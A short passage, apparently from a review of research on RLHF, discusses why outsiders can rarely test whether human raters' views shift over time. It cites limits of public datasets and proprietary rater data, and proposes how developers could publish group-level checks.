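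Outsiders can't apply most of these checks to existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that individual rating histories and details of raters' working conditions are usually proprietary. None of the studies described here includes a developer's test of whether its own raters' views had shifted. Anthropic came closest when it analyzed Claude conversations, but it looked for signs of influence in users' transcripts and had no comparison group. A developer that recorded raters' starting views and hid repeated items among their tasks could publish the group averages without revealing anything about individual raters.
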